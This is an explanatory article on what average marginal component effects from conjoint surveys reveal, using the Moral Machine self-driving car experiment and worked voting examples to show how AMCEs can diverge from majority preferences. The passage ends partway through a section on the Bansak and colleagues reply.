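# What average marginal component effects from conjoint moral surveys do and do not reveal

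## Conjoint surveys, the Moral Machine and the average marginal component effect

A conjoint survey asks people to choose between options that differ in several attributes at once. Researchers assign the value of each attribute at random. Marketing researchers have used related surveys since the early 1970s to learn what buyers want from a product. Political scientists began using conjoint surveys widely in the 2010s, mostly to study how voters choose between candidates. The usual summary of the answers is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which measures how much more often respondents pick an option when one of its attributes changes from one value to another and the other attributes vary at random.

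The best-known moral survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and decided whom it should spare. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) condensed about 40 million of these decisions into nine AMCEs. They proposed the three largest (for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old) as possible building blocks for machine ethics. Whether these AMCEs can serve that purpose depends on exactly what they average, and the Moral Machine departs from the textbook design in a way that changes the size of its results.

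### Two profiles, one choice

In the design that political scientists use most, a respondent sees two descriptions, called profiles, side by side and picks one. The features that vary between profiles are called attributes, and the values an attribute can take are called levels. Age is an attribute, for example, and 37 and 77 are two of its levels. *Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the method with a survey of 503 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each respondent saw 15 tables, each describing two hypothetical Democratic candidates for the 2020 US presidential election by ten attributes, including age, race, military service and position on climate change. For each table, respondents chose the candidate they would rather see run against Donald Trump. A computer drew new levels for every profile.

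The choice is forced, so respondents must pick one profile from each pair and cannot answer "neither" or "both equally". Many surveys also ask respondents to rate each profile from one to seven, but researchers generally estimate AMCEs in moral surveys from the choices. The Moral Machine recorded only choices in its dilemmas.

Randomizing each attribute independently lets researchers separate effects that ordinary survey experiments can mix together. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, describe an earlier experiment in which researchers showed people a news story about an immigrant and changed his face, name and country of origin together. Nobody could tell which of the three changes had caused a shift in responses, or whether readers had also inferred something about his education or religion. Real candidates and accident victims pose the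 same problem because their features tend to occur together. When a computer draws each level independently, old and young profiles have on average the same incomes, professions and opponents. A difference in how often respondents choose them can then only come from age.

The effect of age can, however, come from whatever respondents associate with age. Bansak and colleagues call this masking. If the survey leaves out a feature that people connect with one it includes, the effect of the included feature contains some of the effect of the missing one. A respondent who spares a child may be thinking of the years the child has left to live, its parents or its innocence, and randomising the character's age does not separate these reasons.

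Independent draws also create a very large number of possible profiles. Hainmueller and colleagues ran a survey on presidential candidates with eight attributes. Six attributes had six levels and two had two, which makes 186,624 possible candidates. Their 311 respondents judged 1,733 pairs. Almost every pair in such a survey occurs once or never, so the data cannot show how the public would choose between any two particular candidates. Even if they could, a comparison between two pairs of candidates who differ in five ways at once would be hard to interpret. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore proposed estimating an average.

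### The definition

For the attribute age, with the levels young and old, the AMCE of young against old is an average of differences in probability. Each difference is the probability that a respondent from the population chooses a particular young profile over a particular opponent, minus the probability that the respondent chooses an otherwise identical old profile over the same opponent. The average covers every combination of other attributes and opponent, weighted by how often the survey generates each combination. This calculation only defines the AMCE, since it cannot be carried out on real people.

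In symbols, let Yᵢ(t, a, b) equal 1 if respondent i would choose a profile that has level t of the attribute in question and other attributes a, when the opposing profile is b. Let it equal 0 if respondent i would choose the opponent. For two levels t₁ and t₀ the definition is, in simplified notation,

AMCE(t₁, t₀) = Σ over all (a, b) of { E[Yᵢ(t₁, a, b)] − E[Yᵢ(t₀, a, b)] } × p(a, b)

where E is the mean over respondents and p(a, b) is the probability of that combination of other attributes and opponent. The probabilities with which a survey generates its profiles are its scenario distribution, and p(a, b) follows from them. If the designers rule out some combinations as absurd, the sum runs only over those combinations that can occur with both levels.

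This formula averages over three things. The first is the profile's other attributes (a), so the effect of youth covers rich and poor candidates, veterans and civilians. The second is the opposing profile (b), which may be any profile the survey can generate. The third is the respondents (E), which combines people who care greatly about age with people who ignore it and people who prefer older candidates. Each average discards information. In an example from Hainmueller and colleagues, a candidate's income may have a positive effect among conservative candidates and a negative effect among liberal ones, and the AMCE of income then falls somewhere in between. They define separate quantities for interactions between attributes and for the AMCE within a subgroup of respondents, but the headline figure in most studies is the plain average.

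The weights p(a, b) are part of the AMCE's definition, so a different scenario distribution can change the AMCE even if no respondent changes their mind. Hainmueller and colleagues see an advantage in this, because analysts can choose a distribution that matches the cases they care about, such as the mix of attributes among actual politicians. They also warn that a researcher could pick weights that exaggerate an effect. They advise using the uniform distribution over all combinations unless there is a strong reason to use another, and always stating which one the analysis used. Bansak and colleagues had such a reason. They wanted their hypothetical candidates to resemble the actual field, so they made them four times as likely to be straight as gay.

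### The opponent is random

The AMCE for young against old is the chance that a young profile beats a random opponent minus the chance that an old profile beats a random opponent. In both cases the opponents are sometimes young and sometimes old, and they differ from the profile in every other attribute as well. Readers can easily mistake an AMCE of 0.25 for a 25-point preference for the young person when a young person and an old person are compared directly, which is a different quantity.

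An example with one respondent and two attributes is enough to show how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose the profiles are pedestrians who are young or old and who cross legally or illegally, with all four combinations equally likely. The respondent ranks the combinations in the order shown below and always chooses the higher-ranked profile. Each profile's opponent is drawn at random from the same four combinations, and if the two profiles are identical, the respondent is equally likely to choose either.

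| Profile, in order of preference | Opponents it beats | Identical opponents | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, crossing legally | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.875 |
| Old, crossing legally | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| Young, crossing illegally | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.375 |
| Old, crossing illegally | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.125 |

Youth raises the chance of winning from 0.625 to 0.875 among legal crossers and from 0.125 to 0.375 among illegal crossers. Both differences are 0.25, so the AMCE of young against old is also 0.25. Yet this respondent always chooses a young profile over an old one that is otherwise identical. If the survey had asked only about such pairs, the young would have won 100% of the time and the old 0%. The AMCE is much smaller because many of the random opponents are the same age as the profile, so age cannot affect the choice, and because against others the respondent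 chooses by legality. The same calculation for legal against illegal crossing gives an AMCE of 0.5.

The size of an AMCE reflects how often an attribute changes which option respondents choose, given the mix of choices in the survey. Because it averages over respondents, an AMCE can be positive even when most of them favour the other level.

### Estimating the AMCE without a theory of choice

The calculation in the definition needs answers that nobody can collect, since it compares what the same respondent would do in two versions of the same choice. Random assignment offers a way round this. Hainmueller and colleagues prove that, when the computer draws the attribute independently of everything else, a simple difference in means estimates the AMCE without bias:

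estimated AMCE = (share of profiles with level t₁ that respondents chose) − (share of profiles with level t₀ that respondents chose)

The reason is that the young and old profiles in the data are random samples that differ only by chance in their mix of other attributes, opponents and respondents. Adding up the choices therefore automatically takes the three averages in the definition. A linear regression of the choices on an indicator for the level gives the same figure, and one regression can estimate the effects of all the attributes together.

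The proof needs three assumptions. Respondents must treat a pair the same way regardless of where it comes in the series and what they saw before it. A profile's position on the left or right must not affect their choices. The levels must be assigned at random, with every combination the analyst wants to discuss having some chance of occurring. The designers can guarantee the third assumption, and they can partly test the other two by comparing early choices with late ones and left-hand profiles with right-hand ones.

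When designers forbid certain combinations of attributes, the simple difference needs a correction. Hainmueller and colleagues did not allow immigrants in their second survey to be doctors without a college education. Comparing all doctors with all cleaners would mix the effect of the job with the effect of schooling. They instead compare the two jobs at each level of education where both can occur, then average the results with known weights. The Moral Machine uses the same method.

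This procedure does not assume anything about how people reach their choices. Most earlier methods for conjoint data in economics and marketing assumed that respondents attach a value to each level, add up the values and choose the higher total, with some error. They then estimated those values from the data, and the estimates can be wrong if people do not choose in this way. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that their estimate remains valid whether respondents maximise utility, add up weighted considerations, go by the most important attribute first, or settle for whatever seems good enough. This is the main reason the AMCE is popular, but it is easy to overlook that an estimate valid under every model of choice gives no evidence for any one of them. An AMCE of 0.25 may come from a population that weighs age moderately against other things or from one whose members follow rigid rules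 that differ from person to person.

The standard practice is to cluster standard errors by respondent, because the observations are not independent. Within a pair, one profile wins exactly when the other loses, and one respondent's answers resemble each other.

The marginal mean is the share of profiles with a given level that respondents choose. In a survey with two profiles per choice, a marginal mean above 0.5 indicates that respondents choose profiles with that level more than half the time. In the example above, the marginal mean is 0.625 for the young and 0.375 for the old, and the AMCE is the difference between them. When an attribute has two equally common levels, their marginal means add up to 1, so readers can calculate both from the AMCE.

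When an attribute has three or more levels, marginal means give more information than AMCEs, because each AMCE is measured against a baseline that the analyst picks. If children win 60% of their contests, adults 55% and elderly people 35%, the AMCE for children is 0.25 when the baseline is elderly people and 0.05 when it is adults. Neither figure shows that adults also win more than half of their contests. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, observe that most published conjoint studies use AMCEs to describe how favourably respondents view something, although an AMCE is a comparison with a baseline.

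### How the Moral Machine built its dilemmas

Each screen of the Moral Machine pictured two outcomes of the same accident. The car stayed on course in one and swerved in the other, and each outcome killed a group of one to five characters and spared another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they thought the car should bring about. There were twenty characters: men and women, elderly people, a boy and a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, large people, athletes, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Users could also open a written description of the scene.

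Between June 2016 and December 2017 the site, eventually available in ten languages, collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The participants were whoever happened to visit, with no sampling plan. Dilemmas came in sessions of 13, and visitors could play as many sessions as they liked or leave partway through one.

The dilemmas vary nine factors. Six concern the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. Each session had thirteen dilemmas, two on each of these six factors and one with a wholly random mixture of characters. The other three factors concern the situation: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether the groups are pedestrians or passengers, and whether the pedestrians are crossing on a green or a red signal. The site randomised these three within every dilemma. Awad and colleagues count roughly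 26 million distinct dilemmas, excluding the wholly random ones.

The textbook design would draw each group's characters independently, so the two groups would often have the same age or species. In the Moral Machine's age dilemmas, however, one side was always younger than the other. The program drew pairs of characters of the same gender, such as a boy and a man, a man and an elderly man, or a girl and an elderly woman, and put all the younger members on one side and the older ones on the other. "Young" therefore means younger than the character's counterpart, so a dilemma between adults and elderly people counts towards the effect of youth just as one with children does.

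Dilemmas about gender, fitness and species worked similarly. They set a female doctor against a male doctor, a large man against a man of ordinary build or an athlete, and pets against an equal number of humans of any kind. Dilemmas about social status set someone of lower standing against someone of higher standing. For the main analysis, Awad and colleagues left out the status dilemmas with doctors, pregnant women or criminals to focus on homeless people and executives.

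For dilemmas about number, the program made two identical groups and then added one to four characters to one of them. The additions could be any of the twenty characters, including the dog and the cat, so "more characters" does not always mean more people.

Only one situational factor, whether the car stayed on course or swerved, differed between the two outcomes in every dilemma. A dilemma could pit passengers against pedestrians, or pedestrians against pedestrians in the opposite lane, but never passengers against passengers, because that would have required a second car. Many dilemmas had no signals. When both groups were pedestrians and there were signals, one group was crossing legally and the other illegally. Passengers had no legal status.

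This produced the kind of forbidden combinations that the corrected estimate is meant to handle. Awad and colleagues measured the effect of being a pedestrian using only dilemmas that set pedestrians against passengers and had no signals. They measured the effect of the law using only dilemmas with legal crossers on one side and illegal crossers on the other. For the other effects, they weighted the observations, because the site had shown scenes without signals more often than scenes with them, and an unweighted average would have reflected that arbitrary proportion.

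All nine estimates therefore come from dilemmas in which the two levels appeared on opposite sides. The Moral Machine's AMCE for age is the share of dilemmas in which respondents spared the younger side, minus the share in which they spared the older side. The natural reading of an AMCE is nearly right here, although it is wrong for the textbook version. The qualification is that the two sides differed in more than age, since one group may have been crossing on red or sitting in the car.

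The comparison's narrowness matters as much as its directness. The two groups in an age dilemma were equal in number, had the same genders and included no animals. Respondents could therefore weigh age against the car's course, whether the groups were inside or outside the car, and the signals, but not against number. Awad and colleagues open their article with a car that must either hit one jaywalking teenager or sacrifice its three elderly passengers, but only the random dilemma among the 13 in a session could have produced anything like this. The effects of age and number come from separate sets of dilemmas, and neither set required respondents to say how many old lives they would give up for a young one.

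### The nine estimates

Awad and colleagues computed the global AMCEs from 35.2 million decisions. Their article shows the results as bars and prints only two of the values, 0.49 for age in the caption and 0.06 for inaction in the supplementary material. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, a philosophical critique of the project by Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), lists all nine values. Its list agrees with the two printed values and with the order of the bars.

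| Factor | Respondents spared more often | Respondents spared less often | AMCE | Share of dilemmas in which they spared the favoured side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans | Pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| Number | More characters | Fewer characters | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Age | The younger | The older | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Law | Legal crossers | Illegal crossers | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Social status | Higher status | Lower status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
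| Fitness | The fit | The large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Gender | Females | Males | 0.12 | 56% |
| Relation to the car | Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Intervention | Those spared if the car stays on course | Those spared if it swerves | 0.06 | 53% |

The last column is calculated from the AMCEs. If one side of every dilemma has the favoured level and the other lacks it, the two sides' shares of decisions add up to 1 and differ by the AMCE, so the larger share is (1 + AMCE) / 2. The weighting makes this slightly inexact. A 74.5% share of decisions for the younger side does not mean that 74.5% of people favour the young.

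Even for number, one of the larger effects, respondents let the larger group die in nearly a quarter of the dilemmas, although it contained a copy of the smaller group plus at least one more character. Probably few of them wanted more deaths for their own sake. The larger group was sometimes crossing on red, or could only be saved by swerving, and some visitors may have clicked carelessly or out of curiosity. An AMCE reflects all of these influences together. Awad and colleagues also estimated the effect of number separately for one, two, three and four additional characters, using about 1.5 million decisions for each, and the effect of two additional characters matches the overall average.

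Sampling error is negligible at this scale, with a standard error of 0.0008 for age. The assumptions behind the estimates also held up fairly well in the available tests. Awad and colleagues recalculated the AMCEs for each of the 13 positions in a session, for each side of the screen, and for first sessions only, before visitors had seen a summary of their choices. The differences were small, and no effect changed direction. Effects were larger among visitors who had opened the written description, which suggests that misread pictures, if they biased the published figures at all, made them too small. Awad and colleagues also computed the nine AMCEs separately for each of 130 countries, and later used them to group the countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters.

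Comparisons among the nine effects are less robust than the individual estimates. Late in the project, the site began to include a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men. Awad and colleagues excluded these from the main results. In the supplementary material, they estimate that including them with equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and social status, increase the effects of the three situational factors, and leave the effect of number unchanged.

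The halving arises because some pairs have the same age on both sides. Let q be the probability that the younger side wins when young meets old. If the survey contains only such dilemmas, the AMCE is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. In the textbook design with two equally common levels, half of a profile's opponents have the same level as the profile, and against them it wins half the time on average. The marginal mean is then ½ × ½ + ½ × q for the young and ½ × ½ + ½ × (1 − q) for the old. The difference is q − ½, which is half of 2q − 1. The respondent in the example above, whose AMCE for age was 0.25, would have one of 0.5 in a survey that always set young against old. Situational factors have larger effects in the mixed design because they decide more often when the characters on the two sides are alike.

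On the published figures, species would drop to 0.29 and age to about 0.25, while number would remain at 0.51. Sparing humans over pets would no longer be the strongest preference in the table, as it would rank below number and below the law, which would stand at 0.35 or higher. Awad and colleagues excluded these dilemmas because they thought the mixture would make the comparison between the nine factors unfair. That is a reasonable ground for preferring one design, but respondents' opinions of people and pets are the same under both rankings.

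The site's random thirteenth dilemmas provide a second measurement that is closer to the textbook design. Awad and colleagues used about a million of them to calculate how the chance of survival changes when a different character replaces an adult man or woman who stands alone on one side, with no fixed counterpart on the other. A girl's chance was 0.15 higher than the adult's, and a cat's was 0.16 lower. In the dilemmas about species, where equal numbers of humans and pets faced each other directly, the gap between them was 0.58. In the random dilemmas, a lone adult rarely faced a lone cat, because the other side could hold any mixture of one to five characters. Each often faced a larger group and then had little chance of survival.

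## Why a positive effect does not show a majority

A positive AMCE does not show that most respondents prefer the attribute. In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) observe that political scientists frequently read it that way, and they prove that an AMCE can have the opposite sign to the majority's preference. This can happen even if every respondent is rational, meaning that they rank all the profiles consistently and always choose the higher-ranked one. The proof does not depend on careless answers or on small or unrepresentative samples, so the Moral Machine's 40 million decisions do not rule out the problem.

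A respondent favours a level if, when two profiles are otherwise identical, they prefer the one with that level. The majority preference is the level that more than half of respondents favour. Someone who would spare a passenger over an otherwise identical pedestrian favours passengers, even if that preference rarely affects their choices in a survey where the profiles differ in many other ways.

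### The AMCE as a count of wins

Suppose that each respondent can rank all N profiles that a survey might generate, and that the survey draws every profile with equal probability. A profile's Borda score is the number of other profiles it beats in one respondent's ranking, so it runs from N − 1 for the first choice to zero for the last. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda's voting rule, under which each voter gives points to the options in this way. Majority rule instead ranks one option above another if a majority of voters prefer it. Nitzan and Nitzan describe both rules in an article in *Public Choice*.

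The AMCE follows from Borda scores in one step. A profile with a Borda score of B beats B of its N equally likely opponents. With probability 1/N it meets an identical profile and wins half the time. Its chance of winning is therefore (B + ½)/N. Subtracting one such chance from another removes the ½, which leaves

AMCE(t₁, t₀) = (average Borda score of profiles with t₁ − average Borda score of profiles with t₀) / N

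where the averages cover all respondents. If the survey never shows two identical profiles together, the divisor is N − 1. When some profiles are more common than others, the same relation holds for a weighted count, in which a win over a common opponent counts for more, as long as the survey draws the two profiles independently.

Abramson and colleagues describe this as the rule for combining preferences that the AMCE implies, and they argue that it has several undesirable properties. The most important here is that respondents do not have equal influence. Someone who ranks every young profile above every old one adds a large difference in Borda scores to the average for age, while someone who uses age only to break ties adds a small one. In this debate, intensity means how far an attribute decides a respondent's choices when other attributes favor the other profile. It depends only on the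 order of the ranking, so a respondent can have an intense preference without having strong feelings.

### Five voters and four candidates

Abramson and colleagues illustrate the result with five voters and candidates who differ in gender and party. Imai (2020) reproduces the example and its arithmetic in *Discussion*, a set of slides for a meeting of the Society for Political Methodology.

| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
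|---|---|---|
| 1 | Republican man | Democratic woman |
| 2 | Republican woman | Republican woman |
| 3 | Democratic man | Democratic man |
| 4 | Democratic woman | Republican man |

Voters 1 to 3 go by party first and prefer a man within each party. Voters 4 and 5 go by gender first and put both women above both men. Three of the five therefore favour men. The four candidates can meet in six different elections:

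| Election | Votes |
|---|---|
| Republican man against Republican woman | 3 to 2 |
| Republican man against Democratic woman | 3 to 2 |
| Democratic man against Democratic woman | 3 to 2 |
| Democratic man against Republican woman | 0 to 5 |
| Republican man against Democratic man | 3 to 2 |
| Republican woman against Democratic woman | 3 to 2 |

Men win three of the four elections in which a man faces a woman, but they receive only 9 of the 20 votes. They win each of the three by 3 votes to 2 and lose the fourth by 5 to 0. The two elections between candidates of the same gender add five votes to each side, which makes 14 votes for men and 16 for women. Each gender has two candidates, who each face three opponents before five voters, so each gender has 30 chances to receive a vote. The AMCE of being a man rather than a woman is therefore 14/30 − 16/30, or −1/15.

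Most of these voters favour men, and men win most elections against women, yet the AMCE for men is negative. Men lose to a woman only when a Democratic man runs against a Republican woman, because the three voters who favour men care more about party and vote for the woman. The AMCE averages votes, so it reflects the full size of that defeat, whereas in a count of elections it is only one loss.

The Borda rule and majority rule also disagree about the best candidate. The Republican man beats each of his three rivals by 3 votes to 2. The Republican woman has the highest Borda score, with 10 points to his 9, because all five voters rank her second.

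### The same reversal in a moral survey

The same example works for self-driving cars. Suppose a survey describes each person as young or old and as a passenger or a pedestrian, and asks respondents whom the car should spare. Three of five respondents spare the young and break ties in favour of passengers. The other two spare pedestrians and break ties in favour of the young.

| Rank | Three respondents who put age first | Two respondents who put pedestrians first |
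|---|---|---|
| 1 | Young passenger | Young pedestrian |
| 2 | Young pedestrian | Old pedestrian |
| 3 | Old passenger | Young passenger |
| 4 | Old pedestrian | Old passenger |

All five respondents would spare a young person over an otherwise identical old one. They disagree only about passengers and pedestrians, and three of the five favour passengers. The Borda scores give the following numbers of wins:

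| Profiles | Wins per age-first respondent | Wins per pedestrian-first respondent | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 0 = 1 | (3 × 4) + (2 × 1) = 14 |
| Pedestrians | 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | (3 × 2) + (2 × 5) = 16 |

The AMCE of passengers against pedestrians is again (14 − 16)/30, or −1/15. If identical profiles can be paired, it is −1/20. In that case, each age-first respondent has an individual effect of +0.25 and each pedestrian-first respondent has one of −0.5. There are three age-first respondents for every two pedestrian-first respondents, and three times 0.25 is less than two times 0.5, so the minority determines the sign.

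The survey could also use the Moral Machine's format, in which the two sides always differ on the factor of interest. If passengers always face pedestrians and the survey draws each side's age independently, there are four equally likely dilemmas. Passengers win 3 votes to 2 when the ages are equal and when young passengers face old pedestrians, but they lose 5 to 0 when old passengers face young pedestrians. Respondents spare the passengers in 45% of decisions, so the effect is −0.10. This is twice the size of the effect without the direct comparison, and it is still negative even though a majority spares the passengers when the ages are equal.

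The reversal can also occur when respondents add up points for each attribute instead of following rigid rules. Suppose each of the three respondents gives a profile two points for youth and one for being a passenger, while each of the other two gives two points for being a pedestrian and one for youth. All five choose the profile with the higher total. Their rankings match those in the table, so the AMCE is the same. The average number of points for being a passenger is also negative, since (3 × 1 − 2 × 2)/5 is −0.2. Abramson and colleagues likewise report that the problem persists when researchers impose a model of how people vote.

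The sign of an AMCE can change even when no respondent's preferences do. If the survey did not mention age, and respondents assumed that everyone in the pictures was the same age, passengers would beat pedestrians by 3 votes to 2 and their AMCE would be positive. Adding age to the survey makes it negative. Borda counts are known to be sensitive in this way to which options are included, and the designers of a conjoint survey choose the options.

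A programmer who read the −1/20 as a public wish to spare pedestrians would go against three of the five respondents whenever the passengers and pedestrians were the same age. If the programmer instead followed the majority and made cars always spare passengers, that rule would go against all five whenever the passengers were old and the pedestrians young. The majority's view on one attribute is therefore an incomplete guide to choices that involve two. The political scientists who defend the AMCE because it reflects how strongly people hold their preferences start from this point.

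### When the two signs agree

Abramson and colleagues also describe conditions under which the AMCE has the same sign as the majority preference. Some sufficient conditions follow from the arithmetic of the example. Assume that each respondent favours the same level whatever the other attributes are, and let s be the share of respondents who favour the level in question. Then

AMCE = s × (average effect among those who favour it) − (1 − s) × (average effect among those who oppose it)

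where both averages are positive numbers that measure how much the attribute matters to each camp. The AMCE is positive when the ratio of supporters to opponents, s/(1 − s), is greater than the ratio of the opponents' average effect to the supporters'. In the moral example there are 1.5 supporters of passengers for every opponent, but the opponents' effect is twice as large, so the AMCE is negative.

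The sign of the AMCE must therefore match the majority's preference if the majority cares about the attribute at least as much, on average, as the minority does, or if everyone is on the same side. Imai argues that critics and defenders of the AMCE would have nothing to disagree about if there were no interactions, meaning that an attribute had the same effect on choices whatever the other attributes were and whoever was answering. In his view, both sides already agree on what the AMCE is, and differ over whether it is the right quantity for studying elections.

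An AMCE is the net result of the two terms in the formula, so it does not show whether the two camps care equally. In moral surveys there is some reason to expect that they do not. A person who believes that people who chose to ride in a car should bear its risks may spare pedestrians in every dilemma, while many who favor passengers may do so only slightly and abandon that preference when a child is on the crossing. Whether the camps differ in this way is an empirical question, and the answer varies from one attribute to the next.

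### How small a minority can produce a positive effect

Abramson and colleagues provide a method for using the AMCE to bound the proportion of respondents who prefer a given feature, even when the two intensities are unknown. For the simplest kind of survey, the bounds follow from a short calculation.

Suppose a survey has K attributes, each with two equally likely levels, and may pair identical profiles. There are then 2^K possible profiles. Assume again that each respondent consistently favours one level of the attribute in question. The attribute has its largest possible effect, ½, on a respondent who puts it first, because every profile with the favoured level then ranks above every profile without it. It has its smallest possible effect, 1/2^K, on a respondent who uses it only to break ties, because each profile with the favoured level then ranks one place above its otherwise identical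 counterpart.

A given AMCE, a, needs the fewest supporters when every supporter puts the attribute first and every opponent puts it last. In that case a = s × ½ − (1 − s) × 2^−K, which rearranges to

smallest possible share in favour = (a + 2^−K) / (½ + 2^−K)

The table gives this share for a few typical values.

| AMCE | 3 attributes | 5 attributes | 8 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28% | 15% | 11% |
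| 0.10 | 36% | 25% | 21% |
| 0.20 | 52% | 44% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 53% | 50.4% |

An AMCE of 0.05 in a survey with eight attributes could come from a population in which anywhere from 11% to 100% of respondents favour the level with the positive effect. With three attributes, the same AMCE could come from a population in which 28% to 88% favour it. In a survey with K attributes, a majority is certain only if the AMCE exceeds ¼ − 2^−(K+1), which is about 0.19 for three attributes and just under 0.25 for eight. The largest AMCE possible in such a survey is 0.5, so the effect has to reach about half its maximum to guarantee a majority.

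The five respondents in the moral example are a worst case of this kind. With two attributes and an AMCE of −0.05 for passengers, the formula implies that at least 40% of respondents favour pedestrians, which is exactly the share in the example.

Real populations are unlikely to divide so neatly into people who always put an attribute first and people who always put it last. The limits show which shares an AMCE can rule out, and the true share will usually lie well inside them. They also assume that each respondent's preference always runs in the same direction. Some people may favour passengers when children are in the car and pedestrians otherwise. If there are many of them, the share who favour passengers in every scenario can fall below the formula's lower limit.

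Adding attributes widens the limits because each one lowers the smallest effect that a tie-breaker can have. This makes it easier for a large majority to hold a preference that barely affects the AMCE.

### What the nine Moral Machine effects guarantee

The Moral Machine's direct comparisons need a different calculation. Each effect is an average over respondents. A respondent who always spares the favoured side contributes 1, one who spares it exactly half the time contributes 0, and one who spares it less often contributes a negative number. If a share s of respondents spare the favoured side more often than not, the average is at most s. An effect of d therefore shows only that at least a share d of respondents spared that side more often than not.

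Using the nine values that Paulo and colleagues list, the minimum shares are:

| Side spared more often | AMCE | Minimum share of respondents who spared it more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| Humans rather than pets | 0.58 | 58% |
| More characters rather than fewer | 0.51 | 51% |
| The younger rather than the older | 0.49 | 49% |
| Legal rather than illegal crossers | 0.35 | 35% |
| Higher rather than lower status | 0.35 | 35% |
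| The fit rather than the large | 0.16 | 16% |
| Females rather than males | 0.12 | 12% |
| Pedestrians rather than passengers | 0.10 | 10% |
| Those spared if the car stays on course | 0.06 | 6% |

Only the effects of species and number exceed 0.5, and number only slightly. These shares of respondents are weighted by how many decisions each person made. A visitor who played ten sessions counts ten times as much as one who played one, so "58% of respondents" need not mean 58% of the site's visitors. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the full data could overrepresent visitors who took more sessions, although first sessions alone gave similar effects.

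Very different populations would produce the effect of 0.49 for age. In one, a minority of 49% always spare the younger side and the other 51% each spare it half the time. In another, 74.5% always spare the younger side and 25.5% always spare the older. In a third, every respondent favors the young, sparing them in about three dilemmas out of four and choosing by the signals or the car's course in the rest.

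The first population is hard to believe. Nearly half of all visitors would have to never click carelessly or make an exception for a red signal, while the rest showed no leaning towards the young. Most visitors probably did lean towards sparing the young, humans and larger groups, but that conclusion rests on a judgement about what people are like, and the AMCE alone does not establish it. The judgement helps much less with the smaller effects. One visitor in ten who always spares pedestrians, among nine who are indifferent, would be enough to produce the effect for pedestrians. The majority could even lean the other way. If 14% of respondents always spared females and the other 86% spared males in 51% of their decisions, the effect for gender would be 0.12, as published.

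Awad and colleagues write that there would be "strong public agreement" with programming cars to sacrifice the few to save the many. The effect for number is among those most likely to support such a claim, but it guarantees only that at least 51% of respondents, weighted by decisions, spared the larger group more often than not. This does not show that the public agrees on a rule.

About 493,000 visitors completed an optional survey on their age, education, gender, income, and political and religious views. Awad and colleagues split these respondents by each characteristic in turn and found that no effect changed direction between groups. For example, women spared females more often than men did, but men also spared them more often than not. This is evidence that the averages do not hide a conflict between, say, the religious and the secular. The comparison cannot show that a majority within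 any group shares the preference, because each group's figure is itself an AMCE. If every group contained the same mixture of three age-first and two pedestrian-first respondents, every group would show a negative effect for passengers even though most people in it favoured them.

### Effects near zero

An AMCE of zero is also compatible with a majority preference. If one more age-first respondent joins the five in the moral example, four respondents favour passengers and two favour pedestrians. Passenger profiles now win 4 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 18 times and pedestrian profiles win 4 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 18 times. The AMCE is zero, although two-thirds of the respondents favour passengers and none of them is indifferent. In a survey with eight evenly randomised binary attributes, an AMCE of zero is compatible with any share in favour from under 1% to over 99%.

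An AMCE of zero can also come from two equally large groups with opposite preferences of equal strength. If half the respondents always spare passengers and half always spare pedestrians, the AMCE is zero, just as it would be if everyone ignored the difference. When people are indifferent, a designer can choose a rule on other grounds without anyone minding, but when they are split this way, any rule will contradict half of the public in every case it covers.

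Awad and colleagues describe the preferences for sparing women and for sparing pedestrians as weak. But the effect for pedestrians, 0.10, would be the same if 55% of respondents spared the pedestrians in every dilemma and 45% always spared the passengers. Nobody in that population would have a weak preference, and the effect would be small because the two groups were nearly equal in size. A more precise estimate would not distinguish weak preferences from opposing ones. The effect for staying on course is 0.06 with a standard error of 0.0004, so the average is close to zero, but respondents may have paid little attention to the car's course or disagreed sharply about it.

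Each person's pattern of answers distinguishes indifference from disagreement. Moral Machine visitors who did not care about gender would have spared the same gender in both of a session's gender dilemmas about half the time, whereas members of two equally large, firmly opposed camps would have done so every time. The average over all visitors would be the same in either case.

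## Whether strength of preference should count

Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, accept the proof by Abramson and colleagues that an AMCE can have the opposite sign to the majority preference, but reply that a useful measure of voting should do more than count how many people favour each level. Candidates differ in many ways at once, so a vote depends on how much each difference matters to the voter, and the AMCE takes this into account. Moral surveys also ask about options that differ in many ways, but this defence of the AMCE does not carry over to them because it relies on how votes decide elections.

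### How much an attribute decides

Real candidates almost never differ in only one respect. A voter who prefers younger candidates, all else being equal, will still vote for an older one if she likes his policies much better. Bansak and colleagues infer that preferences between otherwise identical candidates explain little about elections.

Bansak and colleagues measure intensity by average rank. In their example, candidates either have or lack each of three attributes, A, B and C, so there are eight possible candidates. One type of voter ranks candidates by A first, then B, then C. Candidates with A have an average rank of 2.5 in this voter's ranking, and candidates without it 6.5. The averages are 3.5 and 5.5 for B, and 4 and 5 for C. They therefore call the voter's preference intense for A, moderate for B and mild for C. Dividing the gap between each pair of averages by the number of candidates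 gives the attribute's effect on this voter's choices, which is 0.5 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.125 for C.

The example has two other types of voter, and Bansak and colleagues suppose that the three types make up 30%, 40% and 30% of the electorate.

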